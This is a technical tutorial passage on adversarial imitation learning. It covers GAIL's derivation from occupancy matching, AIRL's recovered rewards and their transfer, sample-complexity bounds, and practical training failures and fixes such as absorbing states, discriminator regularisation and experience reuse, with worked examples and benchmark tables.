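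The equations are linear, so the average of two valid occupancies is also valid. Searching over occupancies instead of policies therefore gives a convex problem, in which every local optimum is also a global one. This lets Ho and Ermon use the standard theory of constrained optimisation.

### Rewards as multipliers

Suppose the aim is to find the policy with the highest entropy $H(\pi)$ among those whose occupancy equals the expert's for every state-action pair. Only the expert's own policy qualifies, so the answer is known in advance, but the method of solving the problem is informative. It attaches a multiplier $c(s,a)$ to each of the equalities and solves

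$$\max_c\ \min_\pi\ -H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big).$$

For fixed multipliers, the minimisation is ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with $c$ as the cost. The maximisation raises the cost of state-action pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert and lowers the cost of those it visits less often. The process stops when the two occupancies agree.

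Maximum causal entropy IRL has the same objective. Ho and Ermon write that "IRL is a dual of an occupancy measure matching problem". IRL's inferred cost is the set of Lagrange multipliers, and reinforcement learning on that cost gives the policy that matches the expert's occupancy.

In the example of the driver who takes the motorway on 80% of trips, each gradient was the driver's share of motorway trips minus the model's. The fit ended with a reward of 1.39 for the motorway, which is the difference between the multipliers for the two roads. A learner can adjust the costs and the policy a little at a time instead of solving a whole reinforcement learning problem after each change to the multipliers.

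### From matching to classification

Exact matching is impractical with a limited number of recordings. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in them, so the learner would have to avoid those pairs completely, just because of a lack of data. Ho and Ermon therefore add a regulariser $\psi(c)$, which penalises some cost functions more than others. They prove that IRL with this penalty, followed by reinforcement learning, gives the policy that minimises

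$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_c\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c)\Big].$$

The function $\psi^*$ measures the mismatch between the occupancies in a way that depends on the choice of $\psi$. A constant $\psi$ requires exact matching. A $\psi$ that allows only weighted sums of known features, with weights of limited size, leads to Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature totals. That method works in large environments, but it may fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour if no weighted sum of the features explains it.

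GAIL allows any negative cost and uses the penalty

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[-c(s,a)-\log(1-e^{c(s,a)})\big].$$

This penalty is lowest when every pair the expert visits costs −0.69, and it grows without limit as the cost of such a pair approaches 0. When it is put into the definition of $\psi^*$, the terms $-\rho_{\pi_E}c$ and $+\rho_{\pi_E}c$ cancel, which leaves

$$\max_c\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) + \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-e^{c(s,a)}\big)\Big].$$

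Since $c$ is negative, $D = e^c$ lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out the arguments $(s,a)$ for brevity, the expression becomes

$$\max_D\ \sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D) + \rho_\pi\log D\Big].$$

This is the usual training objective for a classifier that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner, so in Ho and Ermon's convention a high discriminator output means "learner". Many later papers reverse this convention. In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018), for example, a high output means "expert".

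For each pair, the best possible output is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}.$$

If both occupancies are scaled to add up to 1, substituting this output gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus the constant $\log 4$. With $m$ as the average of the two occupancies, Ho and Ermon define the divergence as

$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E}) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi,m)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E},m).$$

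The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is zero only when the occupancies are equal. GAIL minimises $D_{JS} - \lambda H(\pi)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus and can be zero. Generative adversarial networks also train a generator against a classifier, learning to produce images that the classifier cannot distinguish from real ones. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys methods that instead measure mismatch by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

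### The same target as distillation

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) states as a theorem that a learner that matches the expert's occupancy exactly also has the expert's action probabilities in every state it visits. GAIL can therefore recover the unavailable probabilities from recordings, which show how often the expert takes each action. If the expert is realizable and there is no entropy bonus, GAIL and direct distillation have the same target on those states.

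Distillation and GAIL need different data to recover the expert's policy. In distillation, one query returns the teacher's whole action distribution for a state, even a state the teacher would never reach by itself. GAIL has to estimate that distribution from many single actions in similar states, and must also run the learner. Even if the learner matches the expert's state-action frequencies perfectly, its policy remains undetermined in states the expert never visits. Bergerault and colleagues show that this can be disastrous in games, where an opponent can steer play into such states.

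Occupancy matching accounts for compounding errors. In Bergerault and colleagues' bounds, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and occupancies add up to 1. If the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's occupancies add up to $\varepsilon$, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the learner's action probabilities instead differ from the expert's by an average of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, the bound is $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount of 0.99, the bounds are $100\varepsilon$ and $10{,}000\varepsilon$. A small error in occupancy is harder to achieve than a small error in action probabilities, so this difference does not make GAIL a hundred times better than cloning.

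When an exact match is impossible, GAIL and distillation can rank learners differently. In the fallen-tree example, the hedging learner hit the tree 32% of the time, while the committed learner nearly always swerved left. For this single decision, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.187 for the hedging learner and 0.347 for the committed one, so GAIL ranks the hedging learner higher, as forward KL does. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, report that both GAIL and cloning often blend distinct expert behaviours in this way, and recommend reverse KL instead.

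Later states can change the result. Suppose both swerves lead back to the same road, while a crash leaves the car at the tree for the rest of the episode. With nine further steps and no discounting, the divergence over the whole episode is still 0.187 for the hedging learner but 0.035 for the committed one, because the hedging learner's crashes affect all ten steps and the committed learner's unusual preference for the left affects only one. Forward KL on the teacher's states would still be lower for the hedging learner, because it compares only the action probabilities in each state.

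### The algorithm and one update

In large environments, GAIL uses one neural network for the policy and another for the discriminator. It works as follows:

1. Collect the expert's trajectories, and give both networks random starting weights.
2. Run the current policy in the environment, and record the state-action pairs it visits.
3. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, to raise the average of $\log D$ on the learner's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ on the expert's pairs.
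4. Give each of the learner's pairs the cost $\log D(s,a)$, and estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted cost from that pair onwards.
5. Change the policy slightly so that actions with a low $Q$ become more likely, with an entropy bonus if $\lambda$ is above zero.
6. Return to step 2.

For step 5, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, measured by KL divergence. Only step 3 uses the expert's data, and no step uses the expert's action probabilities.

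The driver's choice of road illustrates one update. Each trip involves only one decision, so the occupancies are the shares of trips on each road. The expert's are 0.8 for the motorway and 0.2 for the back road, and an untrained learner's are 0.5 each.

| | Motorway | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best discriminator output | 0.5/1.3 = 0.385 | 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 |
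| Cost, $\log D$ | −0.96 | −0.34 |

The motorway has the lower cost, so the update makes it more likely. If the learner computes its probabilities with a softmax, one plain gradient step of size 1 raises the motorway's share from 50% to 58%. A retrained discriminator would then give costs of −0.87 and −0.39, shrinking the gap between the roads from 0.62 to 0.48. At a share of 80%, both discriminator outputs are 0.5 and both costs are −0.69, so the update leaves the learner's probabilities unchanged.

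The learner and discriminator must alternate in small steps, because a learner that completely minimised the first pair of costs would take the motorway on every trip. If the learner overshot to a motorway share of 95%, the next discriminator would assign costs of −0.61 to the motorway and −1.61 to the back road, and the lower cost would move the learner back towards the back road.

### Returning to familiar states

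Unlike cloning, GAIL trains the learner in states absent from the demonstrations. Suppose a learner drifts onto a grass verge where the expert never drove. Only the learner's data contain such states, so a well-trained discriminator outputs nearly 1 there, and each step on the verge has a cost of about 0, the highest possible. A step on the road, where the learner and the expert drive equally often, has a cost of −0.69.

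With 20 steps left, staying on the verge has a total cost of 0. If the learner gets back to the road in 3 steps, the other 17 have a total cost of −11.8. The policy update uses this total, so it favours steering back, even though no recording shows how to do it.

The learner has to find the way back to the road by itself. Ho and Ermon note that GAIL explores at random to find actions that bring its occupancy closer to the expert's, while DAgger can ask the expert. If none of the learner's attempts reach the road and the discriminator gives every state on the verge the same output, the costs don't indicate which way to steer. A discriminator that gives slightly lower costs closer to the road is more useful.

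Robotics researchers still use this kind of signal. *PDM* (2026) uses a single discriminator to train two policies for legged robots, one that tracks recorded motions and one that carries out tasks in the same style. It reports that some randomness in the robot's actions keeps the discriminator from overfitting, but too much makes the reward less informative.

### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained an expert for each task with TRPO on the true cost, then recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They trained the cloning policy on 70% of the pairs and used the rest for validation. The table gives average scores for some of the tasks, where higher is better. GAIL's entropy bonus was zero in these runs.

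| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
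| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

The gap was largest for the humanoid, which has 376 observed quantities and 17 continuous actions. GAIL matched the expert with 80 demonstrations, while cloning with 240 scored less than 60% of the way from a random policy to the expert. Where GAIL scored above the expert on this task, the difference was well within the spread of the expert's own results.

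GAIL also did better overall than two methods that learn a cost as a weighted sum of fixed features. One of them, feature expectation matching, came close to GAIL on Hopper, scoring 3,572 with four demonstrations, but did worse than random actions on Ant with every amount of data tested. GAIL's more flexible cost therefore helped much more on Ant than on Hopper, where it made little difference.

Cloning beat GAIL on Reacher, in which an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than a random policy, which scored −43.2. A small entropy bonus improved GAIL's score to −32.4, still far behind cloning. The methods were about equal with 11 demonstrations. With 18, cloning was ahead again, though a larger bonus brought GAIL to −5.0. Cloning may have done so well because Reacher episodes normally last only 50 steps, which gives errors little time to compound.

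GAIL's advantage elsewhere required a lot of interaction with the environment. Four HalfCheetah demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, but GAIL collected 25 million pairs in that task and 75 million for the humanoid, about as many as it took to train the experts. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce this interaction, since cloning needs none.

These results are also weak evidence of how reliably GAIL trains. For the walking and running tasks, each score is an average over 50 test runs of a single trained policy. In the Walker task, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18, so chance may have had a large effect on individual results.

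GAIL's scores are also harder to interpret in the tasks where a fall ends the episode. Ho and Ermon's cost is always negative, so a longer episode has a lower total cost even if the discriminator has learned nothing useful. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that a fixed reward for every step before a fall is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour in Hopper. GAIL's Hopper score is therefore weaker evidence of imitation than it appears. HalfCheetah is a better test because its episodes normally have a fixed length.

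### Which part of the objective helps

Cloning, GAIL and AIRL would all recover a realizable expert if they had unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, investigated why the adversarial methods do so much better with few demonstrations. They identified two differences. Cloning matches only the expert's actions in the expert's states, whereas the adversarial methods also match how often the expert visits each state. Cloning also minimises forward KL, whereas AIRL minimises reverse KL and GAIL the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

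To separate the two explanations, they built FAIRL, a version of AIRL that minimises forward KL between occupancies. FAIRL shares cloning's direction of KL but also matches states. They then trained each method on 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations from four simulated robots. These are the average scores with four demonstrations, when each policy took its most probable action:

| Task | Cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
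|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, so the direction of the KL cannot account for most of the gap. Both also came close to DAgger when all three used 32 demonstrations, which supports the same explanation because DAgger also trains on states the learner reaches. Ghasemipour and colleagues left open whether reverse KL helps when the expert has several distinct ways of acting, since their tasks did not test this.

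The researchers kept only one state-action pair in every 20 from the demonstrations, which they describe as standard practice in earlier adversarial work, including Ho and Ermon's. This subsampling gives cloning little to learn from, while the adversarial methods can still collect as much data as they need by running the learner. The experiment is good evidence that matching states helps when expert data are scarce and runs are plentiful, but it does not show how cloning would compare if it were given the complete recordings.

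### From a discriminator to a reward

Once the learner's state-action frequencies match the expert's perfectly, GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair that the learner and the expert visit. These pairs then all have the same cost, so in the driver's case, training a new learner on these costs would not teach it to prefer the motorway.

The entropy term reconciles this with the duality, in which the multipliers are a cost that explains the expert. With an entropy bonus, a learner facing equal costs would choose both roads equally often, so only unequal costs can keep it at 80%. Ho and Ermon set the bonus to zero in every task except Reacher, and without it, equal costs are consistent with any policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that occupancy matching constrains where a policy goes but does not ensure that a separately fitted value function is correct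 in each state. Methods that use an anchor action, such as GenPQR, impose that requirement directly.

AIRL recovers a reward by changing the form of the discriminator. The idea comes from *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), which showed that one form of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to an adversarial network whose discriminator receives the generator's own probabilities. Fu and colleagues, who introduced AIRL, applied this to single state-action pairs. In their convention, a high output means "expert":

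$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Training adjusts only $f$. The discriminator needs the learner's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is always available, but not the expert's. The learner's reward is

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1-D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s),$$

so the learner maximises $f$ plus an entropy bonus. After a perfect match, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but that now requires $e^{f}$ to equal the expert's action probability. The discriminator's output is uninformative, while the function inside it has become $f = \log\pi_E$.

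This function is a valid reward in the original environment, but it may not transfer to a changed one. For the driver, it is the turn reward from the junction example, which still favours left turns after left has come to mean the back road. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward to keep, and $h$ absorbs any potential-based shaping. Because $g$ depends only on the state, it has to give the motorway 1.39 more than the back road and cannot reward the left turn itself. This reward still predicts the right turn at the rebuilt junction.

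Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to an added constant if training reaches a perfect match, the true reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the environment is *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked.

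To see why links matter, suppose two state-only rewards, $r$ and $r'$, explain the same policy. They can differ only by shaping with some function $\phi$, so

$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

for every state $s'$ that can follow $s$. The left side does not depend on $s'$, so $\phi$ must have the same value in all the states that can follow $s$. If every state is linked, $\phi$ is the same everywhere, and the rewards differ only by a constant.

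Gleave and Toyer's counterexample is a grid coloured like a chessboard. If every move leads to a neighbouring cell, the cells that can follow a white one are all black and vice versa, so the two colours are never linked. Allowing the agent to stay in place links all the cells. Fu and colleagues say that the environments in their experiments meet the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard control and Atari benchmarks do.

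### What AIRL's rewards can transfer

Recovering a reward brought little benefit when the environment stayed the same. With 50 demonstrations and a reward that could depend on actions, AIRL scored 1,239 on Ant and 1,840 on HalfCheetah, while GAIL scored 1,359 and 1,643. Fu and colleagues call the overall difference negligible. Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's scores to 1,089 on Ant and 892 on HalfCheetah. An engineer who only wants to imitate the expert in the original environment therefore has little reason to restrict the reward this way.

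Restricting the reward to depend only on the state helped when the environment changed. Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new transition rule. When the learned reward also depended on actions, the new policy was only slightly better than random.

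They then tried two larger changes. In a maze, they moved the wall so that the path to the goal went around the right side instead of the left. In the other task, they shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. For AIRL, they trained a new policy in the changed environment, using the reward recovered from the original environment. For GAIL, they transferred the policy itself.

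| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one in the maze. In the ant task, it led the ant to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, but the ant scored much lower than with the true reward. The state-action reward failed in both tasks, so having a reward was not enough to ensure success. The comparison with GAIL does not isolate the effect of the reward, because only AIRL's learner could practise in the new environment.

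Both tasks suit a state-only reward because their goals are mainly to reach a place and to move forwards. A task in which the expert avoids actions because they use a lot of energy would violate the theorem's assumption.

Later experiments partly support these results. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), AIRL with the state-only reward scored −8.07 on a similar maze task and 175.5 on a similar ant task, while the state-action reward gave −19.3 and 46.1. But *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) could not retrain the altered ant with its own version of AIRL, which reuses data from earlier policies. That paper suggests that the leg sizes Fu and colleagues chose may have made the ant easier to retrain. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may also matter. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)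 examines how AIRL's rewards work with different algorithms and proposes a hybrid framework for transfer.

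## How well adversarial imitation works and how its training fails

In Ho and Ermon's tests, GAIL often matched an expert's performance using four short recordings, but it needed millions of environment steps. Later theory explains part of this success, and later experiments show how the training fails.

### How many demonstrations the theory asks for

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) compares how many samples cloning and GAIL need as a function of the effective horizon, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Ignoring constants and model complexity, its bounds require about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples for cloning and $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ for GAIL to bring the gap in return below $\varepsilon$. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) lowers the figure for cloning to $H^2/\varepsilon$ when the expert is deterministic and realizable. A later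 analysis by Foster and colleagues lowers it to $H/\varepsilon$ if the learner also uses the same parameters at every step.

The table gives these for a horizon of 100 steps and a gap of 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return if each step can earn at most one point.

| Analysis | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
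| Foster and colleagues, 2024 | 100 | – |

The cloning algorithm is the same in every row, so GAIL's ten-thousandfold advantage in the first row came from a loose analysis of cloning. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the sample counts are in independent state-action pairs in the first two and whole trajectories in the third.

Rajaraman and colleagues found two more weaknesses in the 2020 comparison. Its worst case for cloning takes the training error as given, so it does not show how many demonstrations a learner needs. Its analysis of GAIL implicitly assumes that the learner knows the transition rule, and even then GAIL's error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ samples, compared with $1/m$ for cloning. The 2020 paper warns that its result does not make GAIL better overall.

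GAIL's bound in that paper has the form

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) \le \frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{policy misfit} + \text{sampling error} + \text{optimisation error}\big).$$

The factor $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}$ is small when the discriminators can easily be combined into the true reward. A very simple set of discriminators makes it large. At the extreme, discriminators that give every input the same score cannot distinguish any two policies. A very flexible set raises the sampling error, because some discriminator will fit accidental features of the recordings.

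The bound does not explain why four recordings are enough. Part of the sampling error is $12\Delta\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/m}$, where $\Delta$ is the largest discriminator output, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level and $m$ is the number of state-action pairs. With outputs between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 53,000 pairs, whereas four of Ho and Ermon's recordings contained about 200.

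### Why a single recording can be enough

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, offer an explanation for tasks where the learner cannot recover from a wrong action. In their model, the expert's action earns one point and leads to another good state. Any other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state that the learner can never leave. Their method, TV-AIL, minimises the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's state-action frequencies and the expert's recorded frequencies at each step.

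Their smallest example has two good states, two actions and two steps. Half of all episodes start in each good state, but both recordings happen to start in the first. A cloning learner with a separate table for each step has no data on the second state at step one, so it guesses. It picks the wrong action in a quarter of episodes and loses 0.5 points on average. If TV-AIL takes the wrong action there with probability $\beta$, a fraction $0.5\beta$ of its second steps are in the bad state, where the expert never goes. Any $\beta$ above zero increases the mismatch, so TV-AIL picks the expert's action without having seen it.

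The same reasoning applies to every step except the last, which has no later step to reveal a mistake. TV-AIL therefore loses at most about one point, however long the episode is. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, resembles this model because a wrong movement makes it fall. The table shows the average gap to the expert's return on Hopper after training on one demonstration.

| Steps per episode | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
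|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2.6 | 571 | 2,543 | 6,241 |
| TV-AIL | 15.9 | −5.5 | 33.2 | −31.8 |

Cloning did no worse than TV-AIL at 100 steps but was useless at 2,000. The paper's test on an artificial task with 19 good states and one bad one is less convincing. From one recording of 1,000 steps, cloning lost 998.9 points and TV-AIL lost 0.7, but the cloned policy had a separate table for each step, even though the right action does not change over time in the paper's model. If the expert visits the good states about equally often, 1,000 steps would almost certainly cover all 19, and a cloned policy with one shared table would make no mistakes.

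The result also depends on how the states are connected. Xu and colleagues built tasks in which every state leads only to itself, so later steps carry no information about earlier choices. On these tasks, TV-AIL's worst-case gap grows in proportion to the horizon. Even on tasks that suit TV-AIL, their bound for cloning becomes better than the one for TV-AIL with enough demonstrations.

For learners with a separate table for each step, Rajaraman and colleagues obtain their $H^{3/2}$ rate with MIMIC-MD, which uses the known transition rule to estimate the expert's state-action frequencies more accurately than counting does. With 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, the bounds on the gap are 20 for cloning, 4.5 for matching the recorded frequencies and 2 for MIMIC-MD. GAIL matches recorded frequencies, so MIMIC-MD's tighter bound does not apply to it. Cloning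 with one table shared across all steps would have a bound of about 0.2, although sharing could help the other methods too.

The problem is easier still when the expert is optimal for the true reward. In tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, Rajaraman and colleagues reduced the gap to about $1/N$ for $N$ demonstrations, with no dependence on the horizon $H$. If the expert need not be optimal, no algorithm can reliably do better than about $\sqrt{H}/N$. The researchers suggest that AIRL, unlike GAIL, uses the expert's optimality.

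Keeping only some of the steps in each expert trajectory, as Ghasemipour and colleagues did in their tests, also puts cloning at a disadvantage. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) say in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on full trajectories.

### A discriminator that wins too easily

If a high discriminator output $D$ means "expert", GAIL's reward is $-\log(1-D)$ and AIRL's is $\log D - \log(1-D)$.

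Early in training, a flexible discriminator can separate the learner from the expert almost perfectly. If it outputs 0.0001 for a clumsy attempt and 0.001 for a better one, GAIL's rewards are 0.0001 and 0.001, which hardly distinguish the two, while AIRL's are −9.2 and −6.9. If the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations, it may give both attempts the same output, and neither reward helps. The typical sign of trouble is a discriminator that is nearly always right while the learner stops improving.

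The most thorough study of remedies is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks with 11 demonstrations each, randomly varying more than 50 design choices. For each option, they reported roughly the performance expected from the best of 13 random settings of the other choices.

Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of the discriminator can amplify a change in its input, worked best overall. A gradient penalty, which discourages outputs that change too sharply, came close, as did dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to stop a classifier from memorising its data. Agents did very well without any of these techniques on the four easiest tasks, including HalfCheetah and Ant, but needed them on the humanoid and robotic-hand tasks.

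For discriminators without internal regularisation, the best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The best weight decay was much stronger than in ordinary classification. Xu and colleagues saw the trade-off from their theorem in their 2020 experiments, where a gradient penalty with a weight of 0.1 or 1 worked better than a weight of 10 or no penalty.

Tuning makes claims about new algorithms hard to judge. Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the observations often affected performance much more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the task.

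### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's reward favours long episodes because it is never negative and most implementations give zero reward after an episode ends. The alternative reward $\log D$ is never positive, so the learner gains by ending the episode quickly, even by falling over.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a task in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the learner instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The best discriminator against this learner has these outputs:

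| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of learner's moves | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives no reward for turning back, but the detour still earns more because the learner collects the first reward twice.

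The same bias explains why a fixed reward can train a passable Hopper policy. When Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, their learner still scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and higher than the score from behavioral cloning.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it can still favour ending episodes early. At the start of training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the learner may get the highest return by ending the episode early.

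Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) addresses this by adding an *absorbing state*, which the episode enters when it ends and never leaves. This state appears in both the expert's and the learner's data, and the discriminator learns a reward for it. The learned reward favors being in this state when the expert finishes quickly and penalizes it when the expert never ends an episode by falling.

In a simulated reaching task with a robot arm, GAIL's reward failed completely without the absorbing state, even with 600 full human demonstrations, while DAC learned quickly. A larger study by Orsini and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis. Without absorbing states, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards in tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage.

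### Differences that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator learns whatever distinguishes the expert's data from the learner's, even if it is irrelevant to the task. If every demonstration of a robot arm were recorded with the lights on and the learner practised in the dark, brightness alone would identify the expert, and no movement of the arm could then earn the learner a better reward.

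Human demonstrations contain subtler differences of this kind. In Orsini and colleagues' door and hammer tasks, the human operators decided when to stop, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps. Human operators may also pause to think, and some of the hammer recordings probably show failed attempts. The learner may therefore be unable to match the demonstrations exactly, and a discriminator can keep detecting it by its timing.

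Discriminators trained on the human data worked better when they were smaller, learned more slowly and had stronger regularisation. They also worked better when they compared only states, without the expert's actions. Including the actions usually helped when the demonstrations came from trained agents instead of humans.

With absorbing states, AIRL's reward did best in every task with artificial demonstrations, while GAIL's did best with human ones. The researchers suggest this is because AIRL minimises reverse KL, which has no upper limit when the learner visits states absent from the demonstrations. GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, so an unavoidable mismatch, such as the extra steps after the human has stopped, does less damage.

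Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are too few to establish a general rule about human data. Their results still cast doubt on rankings based only on artificial demonstrations, which include nearly all published comparisons between GAIL and its rivals.

### Too many environment steps

GAIL's original policy update uses each batch of experience once, then discards it. In one of Kostrikov and colleagues' tasks, replacing that update with PPO, a simpler algorithm of the same type, reduced the steps from 25 million to about 10 million.

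DAC keeps all of the learner's past experience in a buffer and reuses it many times, recomputing the reward for each step it draws with the latest discriminator. Reusing experience cut the number of environment steps by a factor of 10 on average. It is flawed in theory because the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all past learners instead of the current one. Correcting for this would add noise, and the method worked well without the correction.

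Orsini and colleagues also found that reusing old data was necessary for efficient learning. The three algorithms they tested that reuse data performed about equally well, and keeping all the old data worked best in most tasks.

Starting from a cloned policy, which Ho and Ermon had proposed to save steps, gave very little overall gain in most tasks. The policy began well but quickly got worse, because its first updates came from a discriminator and a value estimate that were still random.

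### Replacing the discriminator or the game

In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of methods in a common set-up. Their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

Swamy and colleagues' moment matching keeps the opposing players but changes the discriminator's job. Instead of estimating the probability that behaviour came from the expert, the discriminator looks for the function $f$ whose average differs most between the two:

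$$\min_\pi\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

If $\mathcal F$ includes the true reward, the gap between the expert's return and the learner's is at most the largest difference the discriminator can find. If that difference averages $\varepsilon$ per step, the gap is at most $\varepsilon H$. TV-AIL is one such method and limits $f$ to values between −1 and 1. On Hopper with ten demonstrations, its average gap was 7, compared with 1,397 for cloning.

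AdRIL, one of Swamy and colleagues' algorithms, also doesn't use a trained discriminator network. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes AdRIL as rewarding the expert's recorded behaviour and giving the learner's earlier runs a negative reward that fades over time.

IQ-Learn gets rid of the game itself. As in maximum causal entropy IRL, the function $Q$ determines both the policy, $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$ with $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the reward, $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The learner can therefore train one network for $Q$ instead of setting a policy against a discriminator. In the version that uses only recordings, it minimises

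$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big] + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'))^2\big].$$

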